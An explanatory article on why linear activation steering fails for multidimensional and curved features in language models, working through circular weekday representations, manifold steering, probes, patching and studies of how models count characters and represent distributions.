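# Multidimensional, nonlinear and distributed features that linear activation steering cannot move

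## What does a steering vector assume, and what can its failure mean?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, usually a few thousand long, called an activation. This list is also a point in a space with that many dimensions, so an activation has a direction, a length and a distance from other activations. Activation steering means changing these numbers while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. Some people use it to control a model, for instance to make it refuse fewer harmless requests, and others use it to learn how the model works. For example, if pushing activations along a supposed honesty direction changes how honestly the model answers, that direction probably plays some part in producing honest answers.

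Adding a steering vector often changes nothing. This failure is much harder to interpret than a success, because steering relies on several assumptions and we cannot tell from the failure alone which one was false.

### Adding a vector to the residual stream

Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keep one running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and researchers call it the residual stream. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes it as

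hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + blockₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where hₗ is the activation after layer l and blockₗ stands for everything that layer computes. The stream starts as a learned vector for the token. Inside the blocks, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier positions, never from later ones. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token that could come next. Since each layer only adds to the running total, a vector that someone slips in halfway stays in the sum, and all later layers work on the altered total.

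The standard intervention is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, with as many entries as h, and α is a single number that sets the strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. Later layers receive h′ in place of h. The site is the chosen layer and position, or set of layers and positions. Additive steering uses the same v and α for every input.

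The remaining question is where v comes from. The method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes two prompts with opposite meanings, such as love and hate, and subtracts one activation from the other. A single pair also picks up everything else in which the two prompts happen to differ. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both halves of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that shows the behaviour (flattering the user, say) and the other with the letter that does not. The vector is then

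v = μ₁ − μ₀

with μ₁ the mean activation of the examples that have the property and μ₀ the mean of those that lack it. This is a difference-of-means vector, the most common kind.

Panickssery and colleagues recorded activations at the answer letter and added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Where to extract a vector and where to add it are separate choices, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives them separate symbols. In the smaller of the two Llama 2 models, steering worked best at layer 13 and adjacent layers. Large values of the steering strength α degraded the text, so an experimenter cannot simply raise α until the vector has an effect.

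### The linear representation hypothesis

People expect steering vectors to work because of the linear representation hypothesis, which grew out of the observation that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The hypothesis makes two separate claims. One is that concepts are directions whose contributions to an activation add up. The other is that each concept is one-dimensional, so it can only be more or less present along a single line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) accept that contributions add up but dispute that every concept is one-dimensional.

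Researchers differ in how much of the linear representation hypothesis they accept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, that networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them that way. Known counterexamples are evidence against the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. The survey recommends specifying the model, location, feature and set of inputs each claim applies to, and stating whether the claim is about how the representation forms or about whether later computation uses it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, which differ in what they count as the same representation.

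Any two unrelated concepts together span two dimensions, so the dispute about dimensions needs a stricter definition. Engels and colleagues count a feature as truly multidimensional if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude split into independent parts. Dog breeds split in the second way, since a text that activates one breed need not activate another. The days of the week, which they found arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, do not split in either way.

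A circle is nonlinear only in a weak sense. It lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, the general name for lines, planes and their higher-dimensional relatives. Linear methods that use two directions can isolate, copy or delete the circle, and they fail only when restricted to one direction. An encoding is nonlinear in the strong sense when no linear subspace holds the concept separately from everything else. Finding a circle is not evidence of this stronger kind of nonlinearity.

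### What the addition assumes on top

Even a concept that fits the hypothesis perfectly may not respond to an added vector. Suppose the later layers pick up a concept by taking a weighted sum of the activation, w·h. After steering they get

w·h′ = w·h + α(w·v)

and the last term does not contain h. Every input gets the same push, whatever its starting point. If v happens to be at right angles to w, the push is zero.

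For a concept that is simply more or less present, an equal push is what one wants. Being able to tell a concept's values apart guarantees nothing of the kind, though. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes linear separability, where a linear classifier can sort the values, from directional linearity, where changing one value into another means the same step for every input. A model can have the first without the second. The mathematics of a curve shows how. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image generators, a concept's values lie along a curve γ, and z marks an activation's place on it. Moving α further along takes the displacement

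γ(z + α) − γ(z)

Moving an activation from z to z + α along a curve γ requires adding the vector γ(z + α) − γ(z). If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, this vector is αw for every z, which is ordinary steering. If the curve bends, the right vector depends on where the activation started.

Measurements in language models suggest that the best steering direction varies a good deal. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) took 50 concepts in four models and computed the direction that most raises the probability of a concept's words in a given context. For the same concept in different contexts, these directions mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When a direction from one context was used in another, it had at most about 40 percent of the alignment of the direction computed there. *Curveball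 Steering* (2026) also reports that the best vector differs between regions of activation space.

A shared vector can still help most inputs without being ideal for any of them. It should work better the more similar the inputs' ideal vectors are. Consistent with this, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that across 36 behaviour datasets, steering was more reliable where the differences between paired activations pointed the same way.

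A steering vector also has to be applied at the right place in the model. Billa tried to change answers of "London" to "Paris" in two small models. Steering at the middle layer, the usual default, had no effect in either model, but steering at a layer chosen by a diagnostic did redirect the completions.

So the assumption behind h + αv can break in four ways:

- A concept may need several dimensions inside a linear subspace.
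- Its values may lie along a curve or a curved surface, which researchers call a representation manifold.
- The code may sit in magnitudes or in combinations of directions; the survey by Lee and colleagues lists a recurrent network that stores token position in concentric shells, like an onion.
- The code may extend over several layers or positions, so that the parts nobody touched still settle the output.

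These overlap. A circle needs two dimensions and is also curved.

### The other tools

Since steering alone cannot tell these cases apart, researchers combine it with several other methods.

A probe is a classifier or regression trained to read a concept from activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe may be a small neural network. A probe's success shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it.

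Probes also mislead in other ways. The direction that best detects a concept is rarely the one that best steers it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference of means than those that worked best for probing. A probe's accuracy also depends on how the concept is labelled. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, in which linear probes reached 99 percent accuracy with the labels "mine or yours" but only 62 to 75 percent with "black or white", a result that had looked like evidence of a nonlinear code.

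Whole-state patching replaces the entire activation at a site with the one from a run on another input. It assumes nothing about how a feature is encoded, because it copies lines, curves and magnitudes alike. It also copies everything else the activation held.

Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen linear subspace. If h is the original activation, s is the activation from another run, and P is the projection onto the subspace, the new activation is h + P(s − h). The displacement depends on the input, unlike in additive steering, so patching a plane can move a point on a circle to its target from any starting point.

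Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace from data. The researcher states a causal hypothesis, for example that a variable with the values "high" and "low" determines the answer, and predicts the output if that variable took its value from another input. Training then rotates the axes so that patching a fixed number of them gives the predicted output as often as possible. The share of trials that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

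Concept erasure removes the signal that a linear probe could use to read a concept from the activations, then tests whether the model performs worse. If it does, the deleted signal mattered, but perhaps for a reason other than the concept. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studies failures in medical question answering, reports that erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. By the study's own measure, the model's ordinary work on the task shared 88 percent of that signal.

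### Four explanations of a null result

Some failures have nothing to do with the encoding. The strength may have been too low, or the prompts may have left no room for the concept. Shafran and Geva found that as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 percent of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5 percent of tokens that were already likeliest. If a concept's words are not among those, even a good vector will look weak. Once such causes are out of the way, four explanations remain:

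1. The concept is absent at the site.
2. The concept is present at the site, but the model does not use it there.
3. The model uses the concept there, but no linear subspace holds it separately.
4. The model uses the concept there and a linear subspace holds it, but the vector missed that subspace or was the wrong push within it.

Billa distinguishes three cases: the concept is not represented, it is represented but not aligned with the model's output, or it is aligned and steerable. The second case includes both nonlinear codes and linear codes that the vector missed. Billa treats it as nonlinear, but the test for it applies the model's own output matrix to an earlier layer, which Billa concedes is only one of many possible linear readouts. The distinction matters because a better vector would help only if the code is linear.

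A model's confidence in its own answers can illustrate all four. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers and asked it to rate its confidence. They built vectors for high and low confidence and added them at various sites. Adding the vectors at the line break right after the answer shifted the rating up or down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding them at the colon just before the rating also shifted it, but in later layers, 30 to 35.

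Because of that delay, the confidence rating is plausibly absent from the colon at earlier layers. Probes could read confidence from the line break at earlier layers than from the colon, which fits the team's account that the rating forms at the line break and then moves to the colon. A vector built and added at the colon before the rating arrives would have nothing to act on. However, a failed probe would not prove that the rating is absent. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined ten cases in which vectors changed behaviour although the usual vocabulary-based decoder found nothing, and a nonlinear probe recovered the information in only five.

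One token after the line break, probes could still read confidence, but neither steering nor patching the whole state had any effect, so confidence was apparently unused there. The procedure could detect an effect, since the line break, a case known to respond, served as a positive control. The patching result matters most because it covers every possible encoding at that token. Its one limitation is that copies at other positions could make a site look unused when it is not.

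The successful steering at the line break shows that at least part of the code there is linear, so an example of a nonlinear code has to be hypothetical. Suppose a network stored confidence in the length of the activation and the topic in its direction. If the topics pointed evenly in all directions, the activations for confident examples would average to zero, and so would those for unsure ones. The difference of means would then be zero, even though later layers might depend on that length for every rating.

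Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, show how a steering vector can fail to move a feature that is represented linearly. A model's confidence can mean how likely it is to be right or the confidence it states. Linear probes could read both, but the two probe directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04. On mathematics problems, a vector built from stated confidence moved Llama-3.1-8B's average rating from 45 percent to 86 percent in one direction and 18 percent in the other. Someone who instead built the vector from right and wrong answers, a natural choice, might see the rating hardly move and could wrongly conclude that the model has no linear representation of confidence.

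The 0.04 comes from comparing probes, which are poor guides to steering directions, so that vector's effect on the confidence rating is less certain than the figure suggests. For difference-of-means vectors, the cosine reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in one go. The same accuracy vector might therefore raise the rating under one prompt and lower it under the other.

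## Why can no single vector move every point along a circle?

Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and a natural use of a steering vector would be to shift any day to the next. Simple arithmetic on an ideal circle shows why no single vector can do this, and which other changes a vector can make.

### Seven days in numbers

Put the days on a circle of radius 1, with Monday as day 0 and Sunday as day 6. Day k sits at the angle 2πk/7, so neighbouring days are 51.4° apart, and its position is

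pₖ = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.623, 0.782), Thursday at (−0.901, 0.434) and Friday at (−0.901, −0.434). The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.377, 0.782). The vector from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.868), which points in nearly the opposite direction. All seven steps from one day to the next have length 0.868, but each is rotated 51.4° from the one before.

The seven steps from each day to the next add up to zero because they end where they began, so the average vector for "one day later" is also zero. A difference-of-means vector is zero too if the examples with the property are the later days and the examples without it are the original days. Each day then occurs once in each group, so both means lie at the centre of the circle.

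An unbalanced data set gives a nonzero vector, which may be worse because it looks usable. Suppose the examples start only from Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The four steps to the next day add up to the vector from Monday to Friday, so their average is (−0.475, −0.108). This vector points between Thursday and Friday on the circle, a direction that reflects which days were in the data and has little to do with "later".

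Perhaps some fixed vector other than the average does better. Write dₖ for the step that day k needs and v for the vector that every day gets. The total squared error is

Σ|v − dₖ|² = Σ|dₖ|² + 7|v|²

The steps sum to zero, so the cross term drops out and the error is smallest at v = 0. Adding the Monday step to all seven days gives exactly twice the error of adding nothing.

Squared error may be too strict, since later layers might use only the angle, not the distance from the centre. The table below shows which day is nearest in angle after adding the Monday step to each day.

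| Start | New angle | New radius | Nearest day | Day wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 51° | 1.00 | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | 81° | 1.58 | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | 109° | 1.86 | Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | 136° | 1.76 | Thursday | Friday |
| Friday | 165° | 1.32 | Thursday | Saturday |
| Saturday | 198° | 0.63 | Friday | Sunday |
| Sunday | 0° | 0.25 | Monday | Monday |

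Three days move forward one day, as intended, two stay put and two move back a day. Thursday is one of those that stay put. It started at 154°, and the push turns it back by 18° and carries it outwards, which leaves it still nearest to Thursday's original position. The average shift over the week is one seventh of a day, so an experimenter who looked only at that average would report almost no effect, although five of the seven answers had changed.

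Raising the strength doesn't fix this. The longer the added vector, the less the starting point matters, until all seven days lie close to the vector's own direction, 116°. The nearest day to that angle is Wednesday, so at high strength the vector built to move Monday to Tuesday turns every day into Wednesday.

### What a single vector can do on a circle

A single vector can still move one specific day to another. Adding Friday minus Monday to Monday gives exactly Friday, and the same holds for any pair of points on any curve. When the start and target are both fixed, the difference between their means is the right vector.

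"Whatever the day is, make it Friday" is harder because the starting day varies, but one vector can still do it if later layers use only the angle. Adding a vector towards Friday that is longer than about 2.25 times the circle's radius leaves all seven days closer to Friday than to any other day. It also moves Friday itself to more than three times its normal distance from the centre, where a real model may produce garbage.

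"One day later" is the request that fails for every fixed vector. It asks for a rotation, and a rotation moves different points in different directions. A single fixed matrix can perform it:

p′ = Rp, with R = [0.623, −0.782; 0.782, 0.623]

*Angular Steering* (2025) steers by rotating activations within a chosen plane and presents this as a generalisation of adding a vector. The rotation stays within that plane, so the days of the week still lie in a linear subspace.

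### Finding the circle in a model

In the example above, we knew the plane in advance. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, so we have to find the right two and then check that they represent a single feature rather than two separate features plotted against each other.

For the second task, Engels and colleagues give a formal version of their definition. A feature f assigns a short vector to each input on which it is active. It is reducible if some rotation R and shift c turn it into two parts,

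Rf + c = (a, b)

whose joint distribution passes either of two tests. It is separable if p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), which makes the parts independent. It is a mixture if a share of the inputs lies exactly on b = 0 and the remaining inputs don't overlap with them. A feature that cannot be reduced in this way is irreducible.

Real activations are noisy and never meet these conditions exactly, so the team replaced each test with a score. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b across all rotations, where mutual information is the number of bits you learn about one part from knowing the other. The index is 1.95 bits for seven equally likely days on a perfect circle, and it would be zero for independent parts. The team estimated it by trying 1,000 angles and counting points in a 40 by 40 grid.

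The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside one narrow straight band, whose width depends on the spread of the data. If the seven days of the week sit at the corners of a regular heptagon, the index is two sevenths, because no straight line passes through more than two corners. Applied strictly, the original mixture test would disqualify any finite set of points, because a line can always be drawn through two of them. The index avoids this problem by giving a score instead of a pass or fail. A feature that also filled the arcs between the days would score even lower, though *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) finds that the model treats the days more like seven separate states.

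To find candidates, the team used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many at once. Two dictionary vectors can span the two dimensions of a circle, but the autoencoder would have to use both for every day of the week. The penalty is lower if it learns many vectors around the circle, each covering its own arc. When the team trained an autoencoder with ten dictionary vectors on an artificial circle, the vectors spread out in this way.

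Neighbours on the rim point in similar directions. If one groups the dictionary by cosine similarity, then, a whole circle should fall into a single group. The search has three steps:

1. Group the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild every activation from one group's vectors alone, leaving out activations that use none of them.
3. Plot the rebuilt points along their directions of greatest variation, and inspect them by eye or compute the two indices.

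In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this search sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors into 1,000 groups. The team inspected roughly 500 of the groups and found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in circular order. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among all 1,000 groups on the two indices combined, but another way of combining the indices dropped the months to 105th. In Mistral 7B, the team looked through about 2,000 groups and found the days and months again, but no other obvious case. The team doesn't know whether such features are rare or this search misses most of them.

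The circles usually appeared in the second and third directions of variation. The first direction was a kind of intensity that set the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

### Writing a new day onto the circle

A circle in a plot need not affect the output. Engels and colleagues tested this with sums such as "Two days from Monday is", using every combination of seven days and seven durations. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 problems and Llama 3 8B solved 29. GPT-2 also has the circle of days, but it solved only 8, about as many as it would by guessing among the seven days. It apparently doesn't use the circle for this task.

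In the two larger models, the team changed the day on the circle and watched the answer. The intervention works on the activation at the day's own token, at one layer:

1. Reduce the activations from all 49 prompts to their five directions of greatest variation. Call the matrix that does this W.
2. Train a linear probe P that maps those five numbers to two, so that each day α lands as near as possible to its ideal point, circle(α) = (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7).
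3. Choose a different day α′ and compute its ideal point from the label alone, without using an activation from any other run.
4. Replace the activation with the average over all prompts, x̄, except in the plane of the circle, where the new day's point goes in.
5. Let the model finish, and compare its scores for the old and new answers.

With P⁺ as the matrix that maps a point on the circle back into the five dimensions, the new activation is

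x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

This intervention entirely replaces the original activation with a new position, so activations for Thursday and Monday end up at the same point. A steering vector instead shifts each activation from its current position.

In the early layers, writing in the circle changed the answers almost as much as copying in the entire activation from a prompt with the new day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt and the original position no longer affects the answer. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer scored an average of 2.58 higher than the old one, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer.

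The probe had learned its circle from these prompts, so the team repeated the test with the plane that the autoencoder search had found in ordinary text. The difference was then −2.01, or about 7 to 1. That plane also transferred better to another layer. At layer 6, it gave a difference of −2.32, while the probe trained at layer 8 gave 0.03, which is almost no preference. The autoencoder plane is better evidence than the probe's circle because it controls the task without having been fitted to it.

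The team also inserted points that no day occupies, at every angle and at distances from the center of zero to twice the normal radius. In layer 5 of Mistral 7B, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. This supports judging the first table's results by angle, at least within that range of distances.

Step 4 limits what these results show. The team averaged out the rest of the activation to remove any other copy of the day, which could conflict with the new one. The experiment therefore shows that the circle is enough to set the day when nothing else at the site contradicts it, but not that the circle would override the rest of a normal activation, which a steering vector always leaves in place.

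In one of the team's comparisons, patching in all five directions of variation from another prompt, while leaving the rest of the activation alone, usually worked less well than writing a new point on the circle. The plane of the circle lies inside those five directions, so the patch also moved the point on the circle. The advantage of writing the point must therefore come from the averaging, from the new point's idealised position, or from both.

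The intervention also doesn't show how the model adds two days once it has represented Monday. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces such sums in Llama-3.1-8B to ordinary base-10 addition.

### Same endpoints, different routes

Steering often needs intermediate strengths, for instance to make an answer somewhat more cautious. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied what happens as steering moves a model from one value to another. They used similar weekday sums in Llama 3.1 8B, but intervened at layer 28 of 32 and at the last token, where the model is about to answer, so their circle represents the answer rather than the day named in the question.

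To fit the curve, they reduced the activations to 64 dimensions and averaged all those with the same correct answer, which gave seven mean points. Then they connected these points with a closed spline, a chain of cubic pieces that join smoothly. A function s maps a coordinate u, the position along the curve, to an activation.

They also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. Each output has one probability for each of the seven days and one for all other tokens combined. For weekdays, this curve is also a loop, because the model puts most of the probability on one day and some of the rest on its neighbours.

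To go from a mean activation h₀ to another, h₁, they compared two paths, with t running from 0 to 1:

- straight: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁
- curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁), where u₀ and u₁ are the places of h₀ and h₁ on the curve

The straight path equals h₀ + t(h₁ − h₀), which is ordinary steering with a difference-of-means vector at strength t. The curved path is manifold steering. Both paths run from the mean h₀ to the mean h₁, so any problems in between are due to the route.

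On the curved path, the probability moved from each day to the next in order. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which the team calls teleportation. Near the middle of the straight path, tokens unrelated to the task sometimes had more probability than any day. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where many of the researchers work, describes predicted tokens that "aren't even days of the week".

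The ideal circle explains part of this. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the point is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, so the signal identifying the day is weak. The angle also changes unevenly. Tuesday and Wednesday are each the nearest day for 14 percent of the straight path, compared with 33 percent of the curved one. The straight path still passes through both in the right order, so if the circle were flat and later layers read only the angle, the output would move quickly through Tuesday and Wednesday rather than skip them. But the real curve runs through many more than two dimensions, and close to the output each day may also have its own direction. A point halfway between Monday and Thursday would then contain half of each and little of the days between them.

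The team measured the mismatch in two ways. They checked whether distances between activations match distances along the output curve. They also added up how far the outputs strayed from that curve on the way, with a lower total meaning more natural outputs.

| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight distance | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
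| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Straight distance does fairly well for weekdays, because days that are further apart around a circle are also further apart in a straight line. For ages it correlates at only 0.36, which is more surprising, because age has no cycle and one would expect it to lie along a line from young to old, the ideal case for a steering vector. Adding the full vector from age 20 to age 80 would still reach 80, but the effect of adding half of it would be hard to predict.

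The straight and curved paths differ in more than their route. On the straight path the team replaced the whole activation, while on the curved path they replaced only the 64 chosen dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. The interventions therefore differ slightly even at the endpoints, where both paths use the same means. This should hardly matter for weekdays, because the activations from that task's 49 prompts can vary in at most 48 dimensions, so the 64 should capture all the variation. For ages, with 909 prompts, this difference could account for some of the gap in the last two columns.

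Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, and the result adds support. They chose a path along the output curve and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The optimiser was not given the fitted activation curve, but its path bent towards that curve. For weekdays, the path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

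The same approach worked for a surface. The team placed arbitrary words on a 5 by 5 grid and gave the model a long sequence in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The activations came to form a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the model's place within a column while its place within the row hardly changed, and the other coordinate did the opposite. Moving along straight paths again produced jumps.

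Manifold steering needs more information than a steering vector does. It requires knowing the concept's values and collecting activations for each one, and for letters, ages and the grid, the team also supplied the order. In all the language tasks, the values were themselves possible next words, which made the output curve easy to draw. The team did not test refusal or sycophancy, where no such list of values exists.

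### When the push changes more than one thing

Steering with a vector can also produce the intended value but damage something else. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers sampled from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution behind the list. Its activations must therefore contain an estimate of both the mean and the standard deviation (the width of the bell curve).

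The team varied the mean and the standard deviation one at a time. Activations for means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, lay along a smooth, strongly bent curve. Activations for different standard deviations, with the mean fixed at 500, lay along another curve. Other models in the Llama, OLMo and LFM families had similar curves.

They then tried to change the model's belief about the mean from 300 to 500. They subtracted the average activation at 300 from the average at 700 and added half of the resulting vector in the last layer. This moved the output's mean to 500, so it would pass a check of the mean alone, but it also made the distribution much wider. Steering along the curve instead moved the mean and kept the standard deviation near 100.

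The mathematics of the bell curve doesn't force this failure. Raising the mean by Δ without changing the standard deviation σ amounts to adding

(Δ/σ²)x

to the model's score for each number x, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the probabilities. That addition is the same whatever the mean was before. A model that encoded the distribution in this ideal way could have had one vector for "higher mean", and Llama's activations evidently depart from the ideal.

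Even the ideal vector would work at only one standard deviation, since σ appears in the formula. The same shift in the mean needs four times the push at a standard deviation of 50 as at 100. The model's activations also mix the mean and the standard deviation. When Sarfati and colleagues added the displacement for a new mean to the displacement for a new standard deviation, the result did not match the model's real activations for that combination.

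Linear probes could tell the nine means apart with 99 percent accuracy in the last layer. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of higher means, because the direction that separates neighbouring means turns as the mean increases. Steering along the difference between the probe directions for 700 and 300 distorted the distribution, just as steering along the difference of means had. Steering that turned gradually from each probe's direction to the next kept the standard deviation steady while the mean rose from 300 to about 500, but not reliably beyond that.

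## Does the model compute with the curve that researchers find?

A curve in a plot is weak evidence of how a model works, because anyone can draw a smooth curve through a few average activations. Gupta and colleagues point out that correlations in the training text can arrange a model's activations for the days of the week in a circle, even if the model doesn't use that circle. Interventions can test whether the model uses it, but the result may depend on what researchers ask the model and where they intervene.

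### Counting characters along a curve

Some of the best evidence that a model computes with a curve comes from Anthropic's study of its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or source code.

The model receives only tokens, which carry no character counts. To break a line in the right place, it has to compute how many characters the line already has, how wide the lines are, how much room is left and how long the next word is. In the team's main example, the line has 42 characters out of about 50 and the next word would take up ten more, so the model predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79.

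After layer 1, a linear probe can read the character count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the counts don't lie along a straight line. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95 percent of their variation takes six dimensions. The probe still works because it needs only a direction in which the count rises, and a curve can have one.

Two interventions tested whether the model uses these six dimensions. Deleting them made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its other predictions. The second intervention replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, only within the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

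These tests show that the subspace matters, but they would give the same results if the curve's shape were irrelevant. The attention heads, the units in each layer that copy information between tokens, provide better evidence for the curve. A head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier token, and it copies more from an earlier token when the inner product of the two vectors is larger. Here the query contains the current character count i, and the key at the previous line break contains the line width k. The team found heads whose weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width.

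A circle shows why this helps. If each character is worth an angle θ and the head adds an offset of ε characters, the inner product is proportional to

cos(θ(k − i − ε))

The inner product peaks when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If the character count and the line width both lay on straight lines through the origin, the inner product would be a multiple of i × k, which keeps growing instead of peaking near the end of the line. A straight line would also need a huge range of vector lengths to keep 150 counts distinguishable.

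One such head isn't enough, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model combines several heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a second curve that represents the number of characters remaining. Deleting or changing that curve's two-dimensional subspace also affected line breaks.

The team then exploited the mechanism by inserting the characters "@@" into the ordinary text. Some of the counting heads also respond to these characters, which mark positions in records of code changes, so the insertion diverted the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Of the 180 two-character strings the team tried, most had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code, and strings that diverted more attention tended to be more disruptive.

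As with the weekdays, a vector can still move one known count to another, but a fixed vector for "ten more characters" would probably work better for some counts than for others. The study does not test this.

### Seven states on the weekday ring

The counting curve passes through 150 closely spaced averages, but the weekday ring passes through only seven, so nearly all of the ring is interpolated. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the points between two days represent anything in the model.

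They fitted the same kind of closed curve σ that Wurgaft and colleagues had used for manifold steering, and moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B along it:

x = a + σ(u) − c

Here a is the prompt's activation, c is the mean activation for the day in the prompt, and u is a point on the curve. If u is the point for one of the seven days, this adds the ordinary difference-of-means vector from the old day to the new one.

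The team used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the layer 2 activation at the day's token around the ring in equal steps. The output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly between days. Steering in layer 28 gave a much smoother response, in line with what Wurgaft and colleagues had seen there.

The team also calculated how far a tiny change in layer 2 moves the layer-28 activation. This sensitivity had a minimum at each of the seven days, and the minima extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. For small moves along the ring, Llama was 3.71 times as sensitive between the days as at them, compared with 6.68 times for Mistral 7B and 1.34 times for GPT-2 XL.

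The contrast was much weaker over all directions combined, at 1.12 in Llama, 1.30 in Mistral and 1.01 in GPT-2 XL. The evidence for seven separate states therefore comes mostly from moves along the ring. The pattern might also come from the vocabulary, since there is no word between "Monday" and "Tuesday". When the team removed the names of the days from the possible outputs, the pattern became weaker but kept its seven peaks.

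The points between days may represent times of day, if they represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues found the same lean with clock times, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the angle tracked time continuously, each day would span that whole gap, so its first and last hours would lie 22° to 30° from its centre. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the angle by about as much as clock times did.

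The team then steered prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the hour that the model predicted. Moving the day's activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance off the ring, along the average difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by −1.8 hours in one direction and +1.1 in the other. Moving it that far in a random direction had almost no effect. The model clearly represents time of day at this token, and a vector close to an ordinary steering vector can change it, but that vector doesn't follow the ring.

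Uncertainty about the day is another candidate. When a sentence leaves open whether the day is Monday or Wednesday, the activation might lie between the two, on Tuesday's side of the ring. The team wrote 6,720 sentences of the form "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and read the activation at the full stop. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to one day's spoke or the other's. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's normal radius, and the angle to the nearest spoke barely changed.

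Averaging all these activations would have given a point between the two days, where few of the activations lie. The team therefore analysed the two groups separately, although the groups for neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly. The team only read activations in this part of the study, so the results don't show that the model uses the radius to represent uncertainty.

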